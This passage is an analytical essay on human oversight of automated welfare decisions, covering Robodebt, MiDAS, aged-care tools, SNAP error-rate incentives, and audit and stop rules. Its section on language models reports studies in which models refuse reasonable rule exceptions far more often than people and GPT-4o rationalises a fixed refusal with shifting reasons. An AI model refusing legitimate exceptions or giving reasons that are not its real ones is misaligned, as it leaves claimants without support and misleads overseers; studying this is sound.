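Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green also objected that a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposed requiring an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight,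 and then to submit both claims to public review.

Later experiments partly support this. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in computers, but people may defer too much to both. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave AI advice on hiring and lending to 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

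None of these experiments involved officials checking real benefit claims. Green's criticism is strongest where the reviewer sees only the data the software used and has to guess whether to trust it. An official with Ana's payslip can find the mistake by comparing the payslip with the database, without having to judge the software.

An agency can also measure how carefully its reviewers work by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into their ordinary cases and counting how many they catch. If they uphold 60 of 100 such refusals, the review catches 40 per cent of errors of that kind. The agency would have to correct the planted cases before any notice went out, and use realistic mistakes, since reviewers would soon learn to spot absurd ones.

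### Assessors who cannot change the result

Some reviewers cannot act on their disagreement with the software. Since November 2025, Australia has used a mandatory Integrated Assessment Tool to set older people's funding for care at home. Assessors collect the answers and an algorithm assigns the funding class. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked to be reassessed because their health had worsened were put in a lower class, and that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review.

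The Aged Care Guide (2026) gives outcomes for some of these reviews. Officials affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 requests that officials decided, 59 per cent succeeded. Like any reversal rate, this figure mostly reflects which people requested a review.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate, but the department only noted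 the recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

The department defends standard results on the grounds that money is limited and people with similar needs should get similar support. That is a fair concern, given how widely US disability examiners differ, but it doesn't require a ban on overrides. The department could let assessors override a result if they give a written reason, and publish how often each region does so. If assessors overrode one class of result in a third of cases, that would also be evidence against the algorithm.

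### What the system may decide alone

With a referral band, the software leaves claims near the threshold to an official. The agency has to set the band by recorded income because it doesn't know the true income. If claimants' incomes are spread evenly near the limit, true incomes scatter around a recorded figure just as recorded figures scatter around a true one. The misclassification formula therefore also gives the chance that a claimant's true income is on the other side of the limit from the recorded one.

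With a typical error (*s*) of 50, the chance of a wrong decision is 5 per cent when recorded income is about 82 (1.645 × 50) from the threshold of 2,000. To keep the risk in every automatic decision below 5 per cent, the agency has to refer everyone with a recorded income between 1,918 and 2,082 to a human reviewer. If each 100-wide band of income contains 5 per cent of claimants, this range covers about 820 of every 10,000 claims and about 190 of the 200 errors. The software decides the other 9,180 claims and gets roughly 10 wrong.

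If officials catch every error in the band, the total falls from 200 to 10, but if they catch 40 per cent, it falls to 124.

An agency can set the 5 per cent limit based on costs. Suppose that checking a payslip costs 20 and a wrong decision does harm worth 400. A check that always finds the error is worthwhile if the risk of error is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 400 is 20. If officials catch only 40 per cent of errors, the risk has to be above 12.5 per cent, and the band worth checking shrinks from 82 to about 58 on each side. An agency with careless reviewers should therefore improve the reviews before it widens the band.

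A band does not catch large errors, such as somebody else's wages in a parent's record, so the software should decide a claim alone only if four other conditions also hold:

1. The recorded figure covers the legal assessment period and measures what the law counts.
2. The sources agree, and no fact or document is missing.
3. The statute leaves no choice to an official.
4. The decision doesn't accuse anyone of fraud or reclaim money already paid.

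Averaged income fails the first condition, and an unsigned Dutch childcare contract fails the second. The Australian payment cancellations fail the third because the wording had changed from "must" to "may". MiDAS's fraud findings fail the fourth, no matter how far the recorded wages were from any limit.

For people near a categorical threshold, the review band can be measured in answers instead of money. Marta, the hypothetical claimant with multiple sclerosis, would lose 14 hours of care a week if the nurse scored one activity one point lower. A program can test every one-point change in a few milliseconds and refer anyone whose tier depends on a single point to a human reviewer.

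### Automatic approval and human refusal

A stricter rule allows the software to approve claims but never to refuse them. Michigan has applied this rule to fraud cases since August 2015, when trained staff began making all fraud findings. The legislature later passed a bill to keep that practice in place.

For ordinary claims, checking every denial takes more work than checking only those in a band just above the income limit. Suppose the limit is 2,000 and 3,000 of 10,000 parents have a recorded income at or above it, so officials have to check 3,000 claims. About 95 of the 100 wrongful denials are among the 411 claims with a recorded income between 2,000 and 2,082. The other 2,589 claims include only about 5, so officials would check more than 500 of them for each wrongful denial they corrected.

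Large errors change this result. If one record in a hundred contains the wages of somebody else who earns more than the limit, about 70 of the roughly 7,000 eligible parents are also wrongly denied, nearly all outside the band. Officials would then correct about one in 35 of those 2,589 claims. At 20 per check, each correction would cost about 700, which is worthwhile if the mistake would otherwise cost the parent two months of benefit. An agency with accurate records could reasonably use the band, but one that often attaches the wrong person's wages to a claim should have officials check every refusal.

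Leaving refusals to human reviewers doesn't by itself increase overpayments. The software pays the same people as before, including about 100 a month who are really over the limit, at a cost of 40,000. But almost all remaining errors now favour the claimant, and an auditor who counts only money wrongly paid out will see no improvement. Claimants may also learn that nobody checks approvals, which matters most for facts the agency takes on their word. Checking a random sample of approvals would deter some false statements and show whether overpayments were rising.

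### Counting errors near the threshold

Auditors will learn little from an ordinary random sample about how a system treats borderline claimants. If they draw 400 claims from the whole invented programme, only about 33 will come from the band between 1,918 and 2,082. If 7 of those 33 decisions are wrong, the sample error rate is about 21 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 35 per cent.

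If they draw all 400 claims from the band instead, the margin for an error rate of 20 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.039

or about 4 points. The work is the same, but the answer is precise enough to act on. The auditors should report errors above and below the limit separately, because a rate of 20 per cent could consist mostly of wrongful denials or mostly of payments to people over the limit.

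Auditors still need to sample some claims away from the threshold, to find mix-ups that can affect anyone. If 1 per cent of all records contained another person's wages, a general sample of 400 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one such record. In both samples, auditors have to establish the true income from payslips or the employer, because Ana's travel refund will look correct if they only compare the database with the payroll file it came from.

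### Stopping and restarting

Reviewing a sample of decisions protects claimants only if a bad result has consequences. An agency should set the conditions for stopping the system before launching it, because if it waits for the results, it can easily find a reason to continue.

For example, the agency could check 200 automatic refusals a month with recorded incomes just outside the band, between 2,082 and 2,164. If the income errors are random with an *s* of 50, about 3 of the 200 refusals will be wrong. If every employer's file includes a travel refund of 50, about 19 will be wrong. If the agency suspended automatic refusals whenever it found 8 or more wrong ones in a month, it would almost certainly detect the refund in the first month. Without the refund, it would suspend them by accident less than once in 200 months.

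The agency could also suspend a type of decision under conditions that need no statistics: when a tribunal rejects its legal basis, when the statute changes, or when more than a set share of notices comes back undelivered. Any of these rules could have stopped one of the earlier failures sooner. Someone outside the programme should have the power to apply them, because its managers may gain from continuing. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. This income weakened the incentive to look for false accusations, though it doesn't prove that anyone tolerated them for the money.

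An agency also needs a fallback in case it has to stop using the software. When a court barred the Arkansas formula, the state had no other way to allocate hours, and new applicants waited for months. An agency could instead continue existing payments and pay new claimants provisionally, at least for claims that the software would have approved.

An agency should have to show that the fault is gone before it restarts suspended penalties. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Australia was about to resume some of the severe job-search penalties it had begun suspending more than two years earlier. The employment department said it was introducing IT changes, better guidance and training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Both statements could be true, since an agency can install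 a change without showing that it works. The department could settle part of the dispute by running the new software on the old unlawful cancellations and publishing how many the software now sends to an official.

### The federal warning to Michigan

On 4 September 2015, nearly two years after MiDAS began, an official at the US Department of Labor warned the director of Michigan's agency by email that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation in which the claimant could answer the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system." The director replied a week later that staff had spent "countless hours" on the manuals and had found no substantive limit on automatic decisions. The ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes both messages.

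By then she had switched off the automatic findings, around August, because her own staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The Labor Department formally found a violation in November. Its warning came too late to prevent the accusations, although federal pressure later helped reopen old cases.

The director also said that automatic fraud findings were unprecedented when MiDAS started, and that staff had no reason to think federal rules prohibited them. That may be sincere, but it supports requiring states to get federal approval before they use software to make fraud findings. With that requirement, state and federal officials would have discussed in 2013 whether the rules allowed automatic findings.

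### What the Australian Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, when the department had paused the scheme to fix problems. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that it was operating consistently with the law.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked the social services department for its legal advice on income averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department's first response left out advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. After a second request the department supplied the advice, but said that the scheme's designers had since taken the legal concerns into account. This was false, because the scheme still averaged the income of people who didn't reply, as originally proposed.

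An early, more honest draft of that explanation stated that it was unclear whether the department had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or the designers had changed it later. Staff replaced this with the firmer version after comments from a manager who had no personal knowledge of the events. The Commission concluded that the deputy secretary who approved the response knew it was misleading.

The department that ran Robodebt withheld documents from the Ombudsman. The New Daily (2023) reported that lawyers at the royal commission showed Louise Macleod, a senior assistant Ombudsman, emails about the scheme's possible illegality that her office had never received. She said the department had not been "participating in good faith".

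But the missing documents don't fully explain the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, testified that he had doubted the department's legal advice at the time and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. A draft of the report had raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out. The Canberra Times reported that the royal commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good", because supporters of the scheme could use it against critics. Glenn could have avoided much of this harm by stating that the legal question was unresolved.

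The government has since implemented the royal commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. A duty to cooperate will help, but an overseer that depends on an agency's account can still be misled. If the Ombudsman's staff had picked 50 debts at random and asked the employers for fortnightly wages, they could have compared averaged and actual income without relying on anyone's legal advice. The Ombudsman's 2026 investigation of aged care was much faster, with a report less than a year after the tool became mandatory, but it also did not test how often the results were wrong.

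### Current legal duties

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Agencies will have to assign oversight to people who are trained, have the authority to override the system, and are able to stay aware of automation bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. The same regulation makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which could help cities that want to test a model as Amsterdam did.

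Under a 2025 memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, US federal agencies must already test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets or keeps a benefit, detecting fraud or imposing benefit penalties. An employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment of its likely effects. Agencies had a year to comply, and must "safely discontinue" high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements.

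The memorandum has two weaknesses for benefit claimants. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an agency that relies on software for millions of claims could argue that any pause is such an impediment. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and renew the waiver every year. The phrase "principal basis" may exclude a risk score used only to select whom staff will check, although the score can delay a payment by months.

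A larger gap is that the memorandum does not count software as AI if people wrote all of its rules, and the EU act has a similar exclusion. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas formula would therefore fall outside both, and only the Dutch risk model would probably be covered. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while Michigan and Arkansas ran their own systems. EU data protection law restricts decisions that fixed-rule software makes alone, but national law can authorise them. A rule affects claimants the same way whether a programmer or a training process produced it, so the duties to test, explain and review should depend on how the decision affects a person.

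Australia's planned framework is wider because it covers automated decisions in general, but it doesn't exist yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025, and in July 2026 the government was still assigning the work of developing the framework. On 7 September, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own version. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight and the power to override high-risk decisions. The bill would also generally prevent software from making discretionary judgements. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no progress after that day.

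The government's disability support bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercising discretion, iTnews reported in July. Parliament has some means of resisting such provisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal legislation, warns the officials who give it drafting instructions that Senate committees will examine whether an automated system could apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should consider individually on their merits.

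From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. This will improve on current practice, since only four of 23 federal agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. A privacy policy can tell a claimant that software helps to decide claims, but she would still need a notice about her own claim to find out which income figure it used.

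## Language models as benefit administrators

Language models can help with nearly every step of a claim like Ana's. Several US states have started to use AI for part of this work in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food assistance that about 36 million people receive.

### What the states are using

Michigan checks SNAP cases before payment with a tool called MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that the tool helps employees review cases line by line. According to ACLU of Michigan's *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026), a public records request, the tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, and a senior official reportedly told state senators that it could target cases "most likely for fraud". After MiDAS, the state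 has good reason to separate looking for fraud from correcting errors such as a mistyped wage.

Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* cites figures from the news site Proof News. Michigan completed 17,500 reviews with MiCARA in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a review. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives each potential error a risk score. The vendor, SAS (2026), announced the contract in June and later reported that the system helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

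Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say these systems help caseworkers decide claims rather than replace them. It is hard to judge how well the systems work. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays, but a state finds wrongful denials only if it looks for them. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested.

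### A benefit cliff for states

States are in a hurry because of a 2025 federal budget law. The federal government used to pay the whole cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of that cost, with higher shares for higher rates. The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures. Nine states have already won an exemption for the first year because their rates are low, according to Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*.

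Like a household at a benefit cliff, a state can lose a large sum over a small change, in this case in its error rate. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9 per cent and $100 million at 6 per cent.

The error rate also excludes wrongful denials, because auditors calculate it from a sample of households that receive SNAP. States measure wrongful denials separately, and the new charge does not depend on them.

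Suppose a state pays 200 a month to each of 50,000 households, and 650,000 of the 10 million total is paid in error, a rate of 6.5 per cent. Of these households, 2,000 have complicated circumstances, such as changing shifts; 1,600 of them receive the right amount and 400 are not entitled to anything. If the state refused all 2,000, it would pay out 9.6 million with 570,000 in errors, and its error rate would fall to 5.9 per cent. It would escape the charge by wrongly denying 1,600 households. Refusing any group lowers the state's error rate if the group's own rate is above average, even if most people in the group are eligible.

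No state could lawfully refuse them all, but it could ask all 2,000 for more documents. If half of the eligible and half of the ineligible households then gave up, its rate would fall to 6.2 per cent. So the lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) seems right to worry about "incentives to deny the benefits in error".

The law also gives states a reason to correct some errors that hurt claimants, because an underpayment of 100 counts as much as an overpayment of 100. The simplest fix would be to count wrongful denials as errors too. In the example, refusing all 2,000 households would then raise the error rate from 6.5 to about 9 per cent, because the 320,000 that the state wrongly withheld would count.

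PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) reported in August that SNAP enrolment had fallen by more than 13 per cent in 12 months. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the fall to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and backlogs. Most of the AI systems are too new to have caused much of the fall.

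### The SNAP simulation

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* estimates what AI review could achieve before the charges begin. The study uses federal audit records from 2022 to 2024, which list each error auditors found in the sampled households and its cause. It compares three ways to choose what an experienced employee checks before payment: a risk score, AI flags on specific items, or both.

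The study simulated a language model's flags without having any AI read case files. The simulation started with the errors in the audit records and generated flags at random, based on assumptions about which kinds of error a language model could notice. A wage that a clerk had mistyped counted as noticeable because the payslip would be in the file, but income from a job the family never mentioned did not. The table gives the main assumptions.

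| Assumption | AI flags | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeable errors that get a flag | 80% | – |
| Flags that point to a real error | 80% | – |
| What the employee checks | The flagged item | Whole categories, such as earned income |
| Time for each check | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance that a check corrects an error that is there | 80% | 50% |

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at 6 per cent or more. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below 6 per cent, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where the combined method and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, for example, AI flags alone failed because there were no more errors that the AI could detect.

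Much of the cost advantage of AI flags comes from the study's assumptions. If 80 per cent of flags are right and staff fix 80 per cent of those errors, each flag leads to 0.64 corrections, and each correction takes about 8 minutes of checking. If a quarter of the categories checked using risk scores contain an error, each check leads to 0.125 corrections, and each correction takes 80 minutes. If only 20 per cent of AI flags were right, each correction would take 31 minutes, four times as long as in the study. The study varies nine other assumptions, such as how many errors the AI notices and how long a check takes, but not the share of flags that are right. Michigan could provide a real figure by publishing the share of MiCARA's flags that its staff confirmed.

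The simulated error rates also start a few percentage points below the official ones, because the public records leave out households that auditors found ineligible. This makes the 6 per cent line easier to reach in the study than in practice. The study does not estimate wrongful denials or delays, and recommends that pilots measure both.

### Who should be helped first

Deciding which of two families needs help more takes more judgement than correcting a mistyped wage. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on that kind of decision with data on 1,584 households that needed homelessness services in St. Louis. Two models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, compared the households in pairs based on their questionnaire answers. The researchers combined the choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole procedure.

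Agreement between two rankings by the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement with the city's official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. The researchers also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions. Given one household that had received intensive housing help and one that had not, the models ranked the first one higher 51 to 62 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The official scores were only slightly better, at 51 to 69 per cent, partly because caseworkers can only offer housing that is vacant.

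Blank answers influenced the models' choices, which is a bad sign for claimants with incomplete paperwork. But both models were small even for 2025, because the researchers had to keep the data on their own computers. In a separate test with ten published pairs of households, larger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually made the same choice when given the same pair again, but different models often made different choices.

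*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), separates two kinds of inconsistency. A model's rankings can be contradictory within one run, placing household A before B, B before C, and C before A, or they can change from one run to the next. Llama's rankings were the least contradictory within a run, while Qwen's changed least between runs, so an agency that tested for only one kind of inconsistency could choose the wrong model. Both tests are cheap and can be done without knowing the correct ranking, but neither would detect a model that is consistently biased.

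### When a rule has an exception

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 models and 303 people ten situations in which following a policy strictly might be unreasonable. In one, a counsellor may hand out food stamps the same day only to families with a gross income of $150 a month or less, and others may wait up to 45 days. When a family's income was $151, 79.1 per cent of the people gave the food stamps at once.

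Across the ten situations, the models rarely made exceptions, however small the breach. The researchers tested six sizes of breach in each situation, making 60 combinations. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have all since been replaced by newer ones.

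The models were not obviously wrong about the food stamps. The question mentioned no power to depart from the limit, and most officials would break the law by paying a benefit to somebody one dollar over a statutory limit. The participants were also members of the public, not caseworkers. The result matters most where a hardship clause gives officials that power, because a model that treats every limit as absolute would make the clause useless.

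Training GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their own decisions reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points, and to 23.6 points in situations it had not been trained on. Agencies should be careful with this method, because a model that has learned leniency from volunteers will apply it even where the statute doesn't allow it. It would be safer to train the model to recognise when an exception might be due and pass the case to an official.

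Posner and Saran (2025) found a similar preference for rules in *Judge AI*. They had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent affected the model's decisions much more than sympathy did, as it had with law students, while professional judges had been swayed by sympathy. The model's approach is better for most benefit claims, because a parent's eligibility shouldn't depend on how likeable they seem. But a model that followed precedent this closely would presumably also have kept the Dutch all-or-nothing rule in place, since the courts had upheld it for years.

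Newer models have done better on a related task. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 real criminal cases, giving them the evidence, the statutes and comparable precedents. For each case, lawyers had written out the court's decision, the outcome under a rigid reading of the statute, and a judgment based on unsupported grounds. The table shows which of the three each model's outcome was closest to.

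| Model | Court's decision | Rigid reading | Unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |

About three quarters of the misses were too rigid. The open-weight models in the test, such as Qwen3.8-27B, missed more often and mostly in the other direction. The cases came from public recordings, so they may have been in some models' training data, although the researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

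Evidence is growing that models can do more than match words to rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concluded that the models it tested showed some genuine conceptual competence in judging whether somebody had broken a rule. However, in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 could track routine progress in a Canadian agency's child welfare notes but missed the cases that called for a social worker's discretion. None of these experiments used borderline benefit claims that a tribunal had already decided. An agency has such files, and it would learn more from running a current model on a few hundred of them than from an experiment based on a war crimes appeal.

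### What better models can fix

A model that reads payslips well makes the income data more accurate. If the typical error (*s*) fell from 50 to 5, the referral band around Ana's limit would shrink from 82 to about 8 on each side, and officials would have to examine 82 of every 10,000 claims instead of 820.

Models could also do work that agencies gave up to save money. Under Robodebt, the agency stopped asking employers for wage details. A model could write hundreds of thousands of requests, read the replies and reconstruct each person's fortnightly earnings, although employers would still have to answer. For MiDAS, a model could have read claimants' questionnaire answers and drafted notices explaining which wages the agency had counted in which week.

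A language model would not have prevented other failures. Matthew Chaplin's employer had kept no record of which days he worked, so even a model that read every document perfectly could only have estimated them. A confident estimate would have repeated the error of income averaging, which also substituted estimates for missing records. A model would also have applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, as any other program would. It might have flagged the result as harsh, but officials had been warning ministers of that since 2012.

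A better model doesn't correct a bad target either, and may meet it more effectively. If Michigan uses a model to find the cheapest way to get its error rate below 6 per cent, the result could be a policy of asking people with complicated circumstances for more documents.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) provides some evidence on targets. It had recent models each set up risk predictions for child welfare 30 times. The table shows how often, without a hint in the instructions, the models mentioned the issue with the target and how often what they built matched the right target.

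| Model | Mentioned the issue | Built for the right target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

When the instructions described the context, all five models built for the right target every time. They were able to do the task, but most of them usually didn't do it properly without that description. This gives a benefit agency reason to write a careful specification even when the model already seems to understand the problem.

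### One error in every file

Replacing many caseworkers with one model changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 claimants have the same unusual feature, such as a payday that moved because of a holiday, and that each caseworker and the model have a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule that applies. If 1,000 caseworkers each decide one claim and err independently, about 50 decisions will be wrong, nearly always between 35 and 65. If one model decides every claim and applies the rule the same way each time, there is a 95 per cent chance that no decision is wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number of wrong decisions is 50 in both cases.

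For partial agreement, let *n* be the number of claims, *p* the chance of error and *r* the correlation between errors on any two claims. Then

standard deviation of the number of errors = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*))

With no correlation this is about 7. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 69, and with complete correlation it is 218.

Correlated errors also make review less effective. If a second, independent caseworker checks each claim and misreads the rule 5 per cent of the time, only two or three of the 1,000 remain wrong, whereas a second run of the same model would repeat every mistake. Because Nevada and West Virginia bought the same product, a fault in it could also affect claimants in both states.

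Simpson and colleagues observed this pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the same wrong answers on every repetition. In that first round, every error the researchers found was a refusal of a person or claim that qualified. For example, a model would determine that an applicant failed the main route but not check the other routes separately. The researchers then added an instruction to check each exemption on its own. Wrongful refusals fell from 7 to 4, but the model now wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent. An agency that changes one sentence in its instructions therefore has to rerun all its tests.

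Repeated errors are at least easier to notice. If one in 16 of the 1,000 claimants appealed, the rate in the Dutch files, the agency would receive about 60 appeals on the same point. Fifty scattered mistakes by caseworkers would produce about three appeals, with nothing obvious in common.

### Reasons that sound right

A language model can write a persuasive reason for almost any decision. In one scenario from DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, a friend asks for flour and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. GPT-4o refused to buy it. It still refused when the researchers told it how to reason, but its justification changed. When told to reason from consequences, it said the friend might be upset, and when told to reason from duties, it said that following the instruction was a duty.

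Experts can usually tell when such text is wrong, but only if they have time to read it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual accuracy averaged 72 per cent and their legal reasoning was right less than 40 per cent of the time, yet the human judges noted that a model's answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another model graded the answers and often disagreed with the judges. Current models would probably score much higher, which would make their remaining mistakes harder to spot.

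An agency can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the system refuses Ana's claim on the grounds that her income of 2,010 is over the limit, a tester can change the income to 1,990 and run the claim again. If the system still refuses the claim, the stated reason was not the real one. A simpler solution is to have fixed code compare the income with the limit, and to use the language model only to read documents and put the code's result into plain words. The explanation may still be badly written, but a program can check that its figures are the ones used to decide the claim.

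### One claim from start to finish

Suppose Ana's agency uses a language model to read documents and write letters, fixed code to apply the rules, and officials to make the decisions the system is not allowed to make. Ana already receives the benefit. In June her employer's file shows only one figure, 2,030, and the new contract with her childminder is unsigned.

| What happens | What the system must do |
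|---|---|
| The recorded 2,030 is above the limit but inside the referral band of 1,918 to 2,082 | Ask the employer for a breakdown, and pay the 400 while it waits |
| The contract has no signature | Ask Ana for that signature by name, and send a reminder if she doesn't reply |
| The employer lists 1,930 in June wages, a travel refund of 50, and 50 for overtime that Ana worked in May | Remove the refund, which leaves 1,980 |
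| Ana sends the signed contract | Refer the claim to an official, with the payslip and the calculation |
| The official agrees that June qualifies | Pay, and send a notice that lists each amount and its source |
| The overtime could make Ana's income in May too high | Refer the question, and reclaim nothing in the meantime |

Ana would have lost 400 if the code had only compared 2,030 with 2,000. If she had not replied about the contract, an official would have tried to reach her another way before deciding. If her employer had closed down, the official would have had to rely on her payslips or, if she had none, on her own account. The model could have helped to read the papers but not replaced them.

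The last row shows a problem that more thorough checking creates. Ana had an income of 1,970 in May and received 400. If overtime counts when her employer pays it, that income figure stands and she was entitled to the money, but if it counts in the month she worked it, her income was 2,020 and she was not. The invented statute doesn't settle which rule applies. Officials had not noticed the question because they had no time to ask employers for breakdowns, and the model will now find it in thousands of other files.

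The question should therefore go to the specialist panel that decides disputed readings of the rules, and the agency should apply the panel's answer to every claimant whose overtime is paid late. If the panel decides that overtime counts in the month it was worked, Ana owes 400 for May because of 50 in overtime, although she reported everything correctly. Under the taper, moving that 50 from June to May would reduce her May benefit by 25 and raise her June benefit by 25, so she would owe nothing overall.
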